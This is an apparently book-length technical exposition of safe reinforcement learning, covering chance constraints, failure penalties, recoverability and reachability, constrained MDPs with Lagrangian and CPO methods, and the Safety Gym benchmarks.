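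The same paper gives an algorithm with the guarantee that the 2005 method lacks. With high probability, the algorithm either returns a policy within set tolerances of the limit and of the best value, or reports that no such policy exists. The paper tests it on the grid and on two versions of a river where tamarisk, an invasive plant, competes with native ones. The catastrophe is a river with no native plants left. An improved version of the Geibel–Wysotzki method was one of the baselines, and it often used up its budget of 3 million simulator calls before its estimates were precise enough. The new algorithm almost always needed fewer calls than all the baselines, particularly when the limit was strict. But these experiments discounted catastrophes by a factor of 0.95 per step, so an extinction fifty steps ahead counted for only 8% of an immediate one. The guarantee in these experiments therefore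 covers a discounted figure, which understates the probability of extinction.

Tasks of fixed length avoid the dilemma, because the designer can leave both sums undiscounted.

### A grid where caution is cheap

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried their algorithm on a grid of 6 × 6 squares with goals and error states. The agent moved in a direction it had not chosen with probability 0.21, and the threshold ω was 0.13. The mean value was 0.442 for the policy of least risk and 0.46 for the policy of greatest value.

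The grid shows how the method behaves as ξ changes, but it is an easy case because even an agent that ignored risk would gain only 0.018, or about 4%, over the most cautious one. In the hospital, the agent that ignored risk would get 9.9 and the most cautious one 8.

### The feed tank

The main test was a chemical engineering problem in which a controller sets the outflow from a feed tank to a distillation column. The column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, and it runs best when the mixture flows in at a steady rate. The streams from the plants upstream are irregular, so they first collect in the tank. If the controller holds the outflow constant, the tank has to absorb every fluctuation and may become too full or too empty.

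Li, Wendt and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows*, had formulated this as a problem with a chance constraint, a requirement that some condition hold with at least a given probability. In Geibel and Wysotzki's version the controller acts for 16 steps, the preferred outflow is 0.8, and the level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75:

P(0.25 ≤ level ≤ 0.75 at every step) ≥ 1 − ω

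The constraint applies to the whole run. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a violation, a run of 16 steps would have a 15% chance of at least one. Every level outside the range is an error state, and ω is the limit on risk. The reward at each step is minus the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8, so the level is not part of the reward.

With a constant outflow of 0.8 and average inflows, the level would rise as high as 0.74 and fall as low as 0.32, just inside the limits. Noise in the inflows pushes real runs outside them. To lower the risk, the controller has to let out more than 0.8 when the tank is filling up and less when it is running low, and each correction reduces the reward.

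Li and colleagues solved the problem with stochastic optimisation, which needs a model of the inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent learns from simulated runs instead, so it can also be used where the assumptions behind the optimisation do not hold. Li and colleagues' method computes the greatest probability with which any policy can hold the level in range, so that an engineer does not require a probability that no policy can reach. The ξ = 0 stage serves the same purpose in the learning algorithm.

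With the same permitted probability of violation, the learned controller kept the outflow closer to 0.8 than the method of Li and colleagues did. But the comparison favours the learned controller because it is closed-loop: it observes the tank level before each decision, while Li and colleagues plan the outflows in advance. If the inflow is low in the first half of a run and the tank is no longer in danger of overfilling, a closed-loop controller can respond by returning the outflow to 0.8. A fixed plan has to make the correction in every run, whether it is needed or not. Some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, must come from this extra information. Li and colleagues also ran their policies on a real pilot column, a kind of evidence that the learning experiment lacks.

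### Why changing κ does not protect the tank

Geibel and Wysotzki also used the tank to compare their approach with Mihatsch and Neuneier's κ rule, which makes an agent cautious by giving more weight to outcomes worse than it predicted and less weight to outcomes better than it predicted. If the danger in the tank comes from random inflows, one might expect a method that penalizes randomness to help.

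A controller that always chooses 0.8 has a squared deviation of 0 at every step, so its return is exactly 0 whether the level stays at 0.5 or the tank overfills. No policy can do better, because deviations can only lower the return. The return also has no variance, since it is the same in every run.

For this controller the agent expects 0 and receives 0, so every prediction error is 0 and scaling the errors with the κ rule changes nothing. The constant outflow is therefore the best policy at every κ, and its violations stay as frequent as before. The other criteria based on the distribution of returns also rank it first. Its worst return is 0, its exponential utility is 0 for any β, and its variance penalty is 0 at any weight, while every other policy scores below 0 on all of these criteria.

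The inflows and the level are random, but the reward leaves out the harm, as it did with the feet in the waiting room, so none of these criteria can take the harm into account. The result is therefore a poor test of how good the κ rule is as an algorithm.

A designer could add a failure penalty to the reward, and κ would then have something to act on. Suppose constant outflow fails in 20% of runs, a careful policy fails in 5% and loses 0.05 in deviations, and a failure costs 0.3 at the end of the run. Treating each run as a single gamble gives these values:

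| κ | Constant outflow | Careful policy | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.060 | −0.065 | Constant |
| 0.5 | −0.129 | −0.091 | Careful |
| 0.9 | −0.248 | −0.200 | Careful |
| → 1 | −0.300 | −0.350 | Constant |

Moderate caution makes the agent prefer the safer policy, but extreme caution reverses the preference. At the extreme, only the worst outcome counts, and both policies can fail, so the agent chooses the one that saves the 0.05. A limit on risk cannot cause this reversal, because 5% is below 20% whatever the reward is. A designer who uses κ has to choose it together with a penalty, and neither is the probability that the plant's operator cares about.

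### Chance constraints beyond the tank

The tank's constraint concerns whether an event happens, while other chance constraints concern an amount. In Geibel's example, a robot has to collect as many items as possible without running out of battery. Limiting its expected energy use is of little help, because a robot that uses 60% of its battery on average may still run out on one trip in ten. Geibel therefore distinguishes MDPs with a limit on the expected cost from MDPs with a limit on the probability that the total cost is too high.

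Markov's inequality can turn the second kind into the first, because the probability that a nonnegative total reaches c is at most its mean divided by c. Keeping average energy use below 5 units is therefore enough to keep the chance of using 100 units below 5%. This limit is safe but nearly useless, since the robot would hardly leave its charger. Error states avoid this problem because the total cost is either 0 or 1, so the probability that it reaches 1 is exactly its mean, as in Proposition 4.1.

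When the limit is on an amount, the policy also needs a record of how much has been used. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses a cost budget and an allowed probability of exceeding it, and lets the policy depend on features of the run so far as well as on the present state. A robot that has used 90 units of its budget should act differently from one that has used 10. A controller that avoids error states needs no such record, because any run still in progress has a cost of 0.

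In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone under chance constraints, such as a limit δ on the probability of a collision during a run. They trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on the physical robots without further training. A limit on expected cost implies the same limit on the probability of failure, but it is stricter because a run in their problems may continue after an unsafe state.

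Their appendix shows how much discounting weakens that implication. With δ = 0.05, a discount factor of 0.99 and a run of 101 steps, meeting the discounted cost limit guarantees only that a policy fails in at most 8.6% of runs, rather than 5%. For a run of 1,001 steps the bound is above 100%, so there is no guarantee. The designer can compensate by tightening the cost limit, but this makes the policy more cautious. Mestres and colleagues kept a discount factor below 1 anyway because it worked better in practice, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

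### What the designer has to know

A limit on risk protects only against the error states the designer has listed. If the hospital lists the bottom of the stairs but not contact with people, the robot can have a risk of 0 and still run over feet on every trip. The tank's error states were easy to list, because a chemical engineer already knew the safe range and a sensor measures the level. Listing every state in which a delivery robot has done something wrong is much harder.

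The list also treats all failures as equally bad. For the tank, a level of 0.76 counts as much as an overflow. If one policy scratches a wall on 5% of trips and another injures a patient on 4%, the second is rated as less risky. The designer can give each type of failure its own limit, but then each type needs its own cost signal and estimate. Many researchers still prefer the simple version. *EigenSafe* (2025), for example, a method for judging how the safety of a robot's policy changes over a long run, merges all types of failure into one terminal state.

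The agent also cannot estimate risk correctly if the state leaves out something that affects the risk. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that this happens in the tank when the inflow at one step is related to earlier inflows, because the present level is then not enough to predict the next one. Suppose a level of 0.7 leads to a violation in 30% of runs when the inflow has been rising and in 2% when it has been falling, and both are equally common. An agent that sees only the level learns a risk of 16% and accepts it under a limit of 20%, even though the true risk is 30% half the time. Adding recent inflows to the state solves the problem, but it increases the number of states, and the agent needs more runs to learn about each of them.

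Some of those runs will fail, since ω limits the risk of the final policy and not the number of failures during training. A strict limit also takes many test runs to confirm. To be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than one run in a thousand, the designer needs about 3,000 test runs without a failure, which take only computing time if the tank is simulated.

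## Failure penalties and states from which failure cannot be avoided

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm in effect searches for a failure penalty that keeps the risk below a limit. Many designers skip the search and give failure one large negative reward. For the hospital robot, a penalty above 190 was enough to rule out the staircase, but that threshold was calculated without discounting. In many tasks the mistake comes well before the failure, and discounting shrinks the penalty with every step in between.

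*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car heading towards a pedestrian. If the car is too close and moving too fast, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately. This state is not on the designer's list of error states because there has been no collision yet. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a failure but every sequence of actions from it leads to one.

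The designer does not have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing how the car brakes. But the method assumes that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a horizon of H steps. For the car, H is roughly the time it takes to stop.

### How large the penalty has to be

In this model an agent that fails stays in the error state and receives −C at every step forever. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and nothing is random. Suppose the agent has to choose between a safe action and one that makes failure unavoidable. At best, the dangerous action brings H steps of r_max before the penalties start, which is worth

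r_max(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − Cγᴴ/(1 − γ)

At worst, the safe action brings r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The agent is certain to prefer the safe action if the second value is greater than the first. Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound grows quickly with H:

| Steps before failure, H | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure |
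|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

A robot that topples ten steps after a bad turn therefore needs only a small penalty. A robot that drives too far from its charger and runs flat 500 steps later needs an enormous one. (H has to include the dangerous action itself. Thomas and colleagues count from the irrecoverable state, one step later, and on that count the exponent should be H + 1. The three values of C then become 0.12, 1.8 and 153.)

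The bound also depends on the rewards for ordinary steps. If these lie between −1 and 0, as in tasks where the designer wants the agent to finish quickly, C must exceed 1.11 for H = 10. If C is below 1, an agent that would otherwise receive −1 at every step gets a higher return by failing deliberately.

A real agent has to learn a model of the dynamics. The paper extends the guarantee to a model that predicts a set of possible next states, as long as the set always contains the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action has a value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the agent's choice is safe. Far from anything the agent has experienced, the sets are so large that probably no action reaches this value, in which case the theorem does not apply.

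### Falls in simulation

Thomas and colleagues based their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), on this idea. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state, uses them to simulate short runs from states it has visited, and penalises failures in those runs. It calculates C from the formula, using the smallest and largest rewards seen so far.

The experiments tested SMBPO on four simulated bodies in MuJoCo: Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, which must not fall over, and a version of HalfCheetah whose head must not touch the ground. The reward was for moving forward, without the usual bonus for staying upright, which would have built the safety goal into the reward. All experiments used γ = 0.99, five random seeds per algorithm, and imagined runs of 10 steps, which worked slightly better than 5. SMBPO earned similar or better returns than four safe methods that do not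 learn a model, with far fewer failures.

The same algorithm with C = 0 learned about as quickly but failed more often. This comparison is more informative than those with the other four methods because only the penalty differs. The other four also lack a model, so they have to experience failures to learn about them. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values reduced failures but slowed learning of the task.

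SMBPO did not eliminate failures, and the theorem does not cover it. The algorithm averages over its networks' predictions instead of using the worst case, because the worst case seemed too conservative and hurt exploration.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, when there is no randomness, a penalty can keep the agent safe without spoiling its policy in other ways. If there is an upper limit on the time to failure from irrecoverable states, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever that is possible and perform as well as any safe policy can. A larger penalty has the same effect, because a policy that never fails never incurs it.

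The size of this penalty again depends on the delay. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf gets −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while it is falling off. The discount rate τ, which sets how far ahead the robot looks, is 1. The penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time, and 295 if it lasts 5. The designer can avoid such large penalties by penalising the robot when it crosses the edge, but this requires knowing where the edge is.

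The penalty needed also depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues also computed policies for a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for holding the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. They then gave a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was near the right height, whatever its speed. A satellite on its way to a crash could now collect reward as it passed through that height, so the penalty had to rise to 111.

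Larger penalties are harmless in theory, but according to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, large penalties can add noise to the policy updates and make agents overly conservative. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent estimates the penalty as it learns, instead of having a designer choose it, and uses its current estimate as the reward whenever it enters an unsafe state, such as lava on a grid.

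The exact result also fails for many popular algorithms, including soft actor-critic, on which SMBPO is built, because they reward the agent for keeping its choices random. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) showed that no finite penalty then exactly reproduces the policy for the problem with failure forbidden, since the agent always gives dangerous actions some probability. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, though, the agent's most likely action in each state is the right one. If the agent always takes that action after training, the bonus for randomness may help. In the paper's experiments, the bonus pushed policies away from cliff edges, towards states with more safe actions to choose from, and these policies coped better with noise in the agent's movements.

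### What randomness changes

All of these guarantees require a policy that never fails. Suppose every route to the ward is slippery, and even on the safest one the robot falls once in a thousand trips. If a delivery earns a reward of 10, a penalty above 9,990 for falling makes the robot stay in the pharmacy. A larger penalty can now do harm, so the designer must again decide how many deliveries one fall is worth. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold under random dynamics if some policy can still avoid failure with certainty. If none can, they expect penalties to harm performance and recommend a limit on risk.

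But a penalty cannot always reproduce a limit on risk either. In their counter-example, an agent can stay put for no reward, or take a reward of 1 and then fail. The limit on risk allows it to fail with probability 0.1. With a penalty below 10 the agent always fails, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At 10 all policies are equally good, so the learning algorithm may return any of them, including one that always fails.

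In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a penalty C for random dynamics, but they did not test it. They call an action p-irrecoverable if it leads to failure with probability at least p even under the best later policy, and they assume that failure then comes within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C divides by qγᴴ − p, which has to be positive. But they also remark that q cannot exceed p. If so, qγᴴ − p is negative and no penalty satisfies their inequality.

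The argument still works if there is a gap in risk between acceptable and dangerous actions. If every action has either a risk below 1% or at least a 50% chance of failure within ten steps, then C = 1.3 is enough for rewards between 0 and 1. Without a gap, one action may fail in 0.9% of runs and another in 1.1%, and a little extra reward can outweigh the difference in risk.

### Fatal transitions in a gas turbine

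Some researchers label states as dangerous before a failure occurs. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues wanted an agent to explore the controls of an industrial plant without ever damaging it. They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold, so the reward must already reflect the damage. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

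The test problem was a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also make the combustion chamber hum, which can damage the turbine. At each step the agent raises or lowers the fuel level f by 0.05, or leaves it unchanged. The new humming level is 2f times the old one, with a minimum of f/5, so humming grows when f is above 0.5. Power raises the reward, humming lowers it, and a transition with a reward below −1 is fatal.

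Suppose the agent starts at f = 0.5 with a humming level of 0.1 and adds fuel at every step. At f = 0.85 the humming is 0.98, and the agent can still back off safely. One more increase takes f to 0.9 and earns a reward of 3.14, the highest so far and well above the 1.166 per step that the best policy averages. But the humming is now 1.76. Even if the agent cuts fuel at every step from then on, the humming passes 10 and the fourth transition is fatal. The state at 0.85 is critical, and the state at 0.9 is supercritical.

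Hans and colleagues use two components to avoid states from which failure is inevitable. The first is a backup policy that returns the system to a known safe region. This can be the plant's existing controller, if it is safe, or the agent can learn one by maximising the lowest single reward still to come, whereas Heger's criterion uses the worst total reward. The second is a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then switched to the backup policy. The agent tries only actions for which this estimate is high enough, and it explores outwards from its starting state level by level.

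In both experiments, the agent explored most of the safe region without a fatal transition. It used a hand-written backup policy in one experiment and a backup policy learned from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher in the other. The learned backup was less safe, so the agent rejected more actions than necessary and explored a smaller area. Policies trained on the collected data averaged between 1.132 and 1.166, and the best of them matched the optimum.

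The turbine has only two state variables and no randomness, and the researchers had not yet tried the method on a real plant. The definitions are also as strict about chance as Heger's worst-case criterion. If every action carries some risk of a fatal transition, however small, every state is supercritical and the agent has nothing safe to explore.

### Being able to get home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from an assumption behind most exploration algorithms, that the environment is ergodic. This means that the agent can reach any state from any other by some policy, so it can eventually undo every mistake. A helicopter that has crashed cannot. (The authors of *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) are concerned with a different property, the ergodicity of the rewards.)

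Moldovan and Abbeel treat being unable to return as the danger. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent following it and recalled at a random time can get back to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both random outcomes and the agent's uncertainty about the terrain.

The definition requires one return policy that works well enough across all the models the agent considers possible. It is not enough for each model to have its own way back. For example, a robot may know that either the left or the right corridor leads home, but not which one. If the wrong corridor is a trap, knowing that one of them leads home does not ensure that the robot can get back.

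Averaging the models does not work either. If a door is either always locked or always open, with equal probability, then in the average model it opens on half of all attempts. A robot that keeps trying therefore seems certain to get through, but if the door is locked, it will wait forever. The error arises because averaging turns epistemic uncertainty about the door into aleatoric uncertainty about each attempt.

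Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Their algorithm computes the best return policy and a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state. It then explores as much as it can while keeping this bound high enough. The stricter condition makes the algorithm more cautious. In one small grid, it treated a step with a 20% risk as if the risk were 40%.

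Their main test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of real Martian terrain, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. It started with a rough height map from orbit and measured nearby heights more precisely as it drove. The researchers scored each run of 15,000 steps by how much it reduced the map's entropy, or uncertainty.

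| Required chance of getting home, δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet δ = 0.98 in the average model did just as badly. No policy could meet δ = 1. The results cover a single area, and the model treats the heights of neighbouring squares as independent, which they are not in real terrain. Still, the results show that a safety requirement can help an agent learn more when the environment contains traps.

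With this encoding, the designer doesn't have to list failures but does have to define "home" carefully. If the hospital robot's state includes whether it has medicines on board, a delivery is irreversible and the robot can never return to its exact starting state, so the designer would have to define home as a place. A robot that can always drive back to the pharmacy may still have run over people's feet or caused other damage. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a later study of Mars exploration, therefore combines the return requirement with a separate safety threshold.

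### Learning what is recoverable

Recent methods estimate recoverability with neural networks. Many build on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the basic formula. Let h(s) be a number that is at most 0 in safe states and positive in failures. The agent learns

V(s) = min over policies of max over time of h(sₜ)

If V(s) is at most 0, some policy can stay safe forever from s, and if it is positive, s is a failure or irrecoverable. This is close to the backup policy of Hans and colleagues. Both are based on the single worst moment of a run, so discounting does not have to shrink a late failure. But a network only approximates V, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which uses this approach, warns that its learned version is not by itself a safety guarantee.

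In practice, which states are recoverable depends on the backup policy. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small drone had to fly a loop beneath a ceiling. A hand-designed backup policy could bring it to safety from 60% of the states tested, and a learned one from 84%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. With the learned policy, the drone had more room to fly and followed the loop more closely.

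An agent can also learn to stay in states from which its recovery policy works. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compared two versions of an algorithm that shared the same weak recovery policy for Ant. One version also trained the main policy to avoid states from which recovery tended to fail. Its recoveries succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 70.4% for the other version. The two versions did equally well on two other bodies, which had reliable recovery policies.

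Randomness remains difficult to handle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) requires a high probability, rather than certainty, of recovery within a fixed number of steps. But a constant risk at each step still makes failure certain eventually. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) applies this point to irreversible states and agents that work without resets. At a risk of 0.001 per step, an agent has a 37% chance of avoiding such a state for 1,000 steps and a 0.7% chance of avoiding it for 5,000.

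*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) compares its algorithm with two reachability methods, RCRL and RESPO, on a grid with random moves. RCRL and RESPO often entered unsafe states, while the paper's algorithm never did in the final evaluation. The researchers ran RCRL and RESPO themselves, so the size of the difference needs independent confirmation.

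*Learning to Undo* (2025) reports more than 99.8% fewer falls on a standard cliff grid. Its agent learns to predict whether it can get back to safe states, and the algorithm restores an earlier checkpoint when a step looks too risky. This is possible at any time in a simulator, but not for a hospital robot that is already falling down the stairs.

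## Danger as a cost with a limit: Safety Gym

A fall down the stairs ends the hospital robot's trip, but the robot can run over someone's foot and keep going, possibly over more feet. A cost signal can count each contact, whereas an error state would end the run at the first one, so running over one foot would look the same as running over ten.

In a constrained MDP with a cost c at each step and a cost limit d, the problem is to

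maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. The standard reference on such problems is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), whose main results Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the number of states is moderate, linear programming solves the problem exactly. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the limit is just one more linear condition.

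As in the choice between the staircase and the ramp, the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose the route through the waiting room causes one contact per trip and gives a return of 7.29, while the corridor causes none and gives 5.90. If the limit is an average of 0.02 contacts per trip, the best policy randomly chooses the waiting room with a probability of one in fifty, for an average return of 5.93.

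### The Lagrangian method

Linear programming is impractical when the policy is a neural network and the states are continuous. The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty during training. It uses a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the price of one unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, provided that reward and cost have the same discount factor.

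To find the right λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. For a policy within the limit, J_c − d is at most 0, so L is at least as high as the policy's return. This means that g(λ) can never be lower than the best return allowed, and the method looks for the λ that brings it down as far as possible. The slope of g is d − J_c, so a step of size η downhill gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

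Training repeats three steps. The agent runs its current policy and measures J_c, then improves the policy for the reward r − λc. Finally, it raises λ if J_c is over the limit or lowers λ if J_c is under it.

Suppose η = 0.5, λ starts at 0, and the robot always switches at once to the route with the higher score. It begins in the waiting room, where J_c = 1, and the first three updates raise λ to 0.49, 0.98 and 1.47. The waiting room's return is about 1.39 higher than the corridor's, so the robot switches to the corridor when λ reaches 1.47. Its cost is now 0, and each update lowers λ by only 0.01. After nine of these updates λ is 1.38, and the robot goes back to the waiting room for one round, which raises λ to 1.87. From then on it spends 49 rounds in the corridor for each round in the waiting room.

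The average cost over this cycle is exactly 0.02, but no single round has that cost. A designer who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a robot that always goes through the waiting room. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, so the swings are less abrupt, but oscillation of the cost around the limit is a well-known weakness of the method.

Geibel and Wysotzki's search only lowers the penalty and lets the agent learn again at each setting, whereas the Lagrangian method raises or lowers the penalty while the agent is learning. This saves time, but the penalty can adjust too slowly when the agent's behaviour changes. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. It stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run,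 after about 350 policy updates. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could substantially lower their return.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit, at least approximately. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update.

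The agent first collects runs with its current policy. From these it can estimate the return and cost of other policies, but only of similar ones, since a very different policy would visit states that the data does not cover. CPO therefore considers only policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ. This neighbourhood is called a trust region. For each candidate the algorithm estimates

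new cost ≈ current cost + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

where A_c(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a in state s and then returning to the current policy. The average is over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new one would take. CPO then picks the candidate with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is at most d. Suppose the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25. A candidate that adds 10 to the return and 3 to the cost is allowed, while one that adds 15 and 8 is not. If no candidate meets the limit, the algorithm ignores reward for that update and only lowers the cost.

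The paper proves that an exact update of this kind cannot exceed the limit by more than

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. The guarantee is weak at common settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess can be as large as 1,400ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total can never be above 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. The algorithm also approximates the update in order to handle large networks.

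In the paper's experiments, CPO nevertheless kept the cost close to the limit for a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, while the Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. Most of these experiments made the cost stricter by adding a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Without this addition, CPO still came close to meeting the limit.

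### The robots and hazards of Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) complained in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that every paper on safe exploration used its own tasks, which made methods hard to compare. They released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with a reward and a separate cost, and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem.

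Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels. Doggo has four legs and first has to learn to walk. Each robot can do one of three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing a series of highlighted buttons, or pushing a box to a series of goals. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every run, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path.

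Five kinds of object can trigger a cost. Hazards are circles on the floor that a robot can enter but should not. Vases are light blocks that it should not touch or move, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. In the button task, pressing the wrong button also triggers a cost. By default, the cost is 1 at every step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. These unsafe situations are all hazard states, in the sense that the run continues afterwards.

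Safety Gym has 18 tasks with constraints, made from nine combinations of robot and task at two levels of difficulty each. Another nine tasks have no unsafe objects and are used to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all. The easier goal task also contains one vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost.

Every run lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 for all their experiments. A policy may therefore average 25 steps of unsafe contact per run, or 2.5% of its time. These could be 25 brief touches or a single push that lasts 25 steps. The costs are summed without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the same rate of contact would add up to about 2.5, so a designer who copies the limit of 25 into a discounted problem allows about ten times as much contact.

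### The comparison in 2019

Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which both keep each change to the policy small. They ran each with and without a Lagrangian multiplier, and added CPO. The results are averages over the 18 tasks and three random seeds per task, with PPO scaled to 1:

| Algorithm | Return | Excess of cost over the limit | Cost per step during all of training |
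|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but it exceeded the limit by more than half the amount that PPO did, and PPO ignored cost. This contradicted the 2017 paper, which Achiam also worked on. Ray and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to approximation errors, which mattered more on these harder tasks. They had also left out the learned safety margin, so their version of CPO differed slightly from the one that had done well before.

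With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054 on the same scale. Unconstrained agents learned to walk and do the tasks, so the robot was controllable, but the agents that nearly met the limit got almost nothing done.

### Safety-Gymnasium and the record since

The simulator interface behind Safety Gym stopped receiving updates after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced it in *Safety-Gymnasium*, which has two more robots, camera input, tasks for several agents, and tasks in which a simulated body must run without exceeding a speed limit. They also published implementations of 16 algorithms and kept the cost limit of 25.

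On the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% and the reward by 45% compared with PPO. The navigation tasks were harder. PPO-Lagrangian ended within the cost limit on 14 of the 20 easier ones, and CPO on 8. Agents that met the limit often did very little. On the button task with Car, PPO got a reward of 15.74 with 399 unsafe steps per run, while PPO-Lagrangian got 0.11 with 12 unsafe steps.

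Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung more widely around the limit than CPO's. The multiplier oscillates if η is high, but lowering η slows training. A PID controller, a standard engineering tool, reduces the swings. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated excess cost, while a PID controller also responds to the present excess and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases of its method. It reports less oscillation, though so far only in simulation.

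Results from 2026 differ on how well the basic method works. In *CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark with eight environments, PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline that met every cost limit on the two harder levels. But in *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the limit for long periods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and CPO stayed near or above it. The tasks differ, and *SteinGate* uses these methods as baselines for its own new algorithm. Because Lagrangian methods are so sensitive to their settings, tuning may also explain some of the difference. Setting a cost limit therefore does not ensure that the trained policy meets it.

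### A limit or an exchange rate

Keeping cost separate from reward lets the designer set a limit on danger directly, even though the Lagrangian method ends up subtracting one from the other. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. This is easier because a person can judge whether a collision rate is acceptable, but would have to guess which fine produces it.

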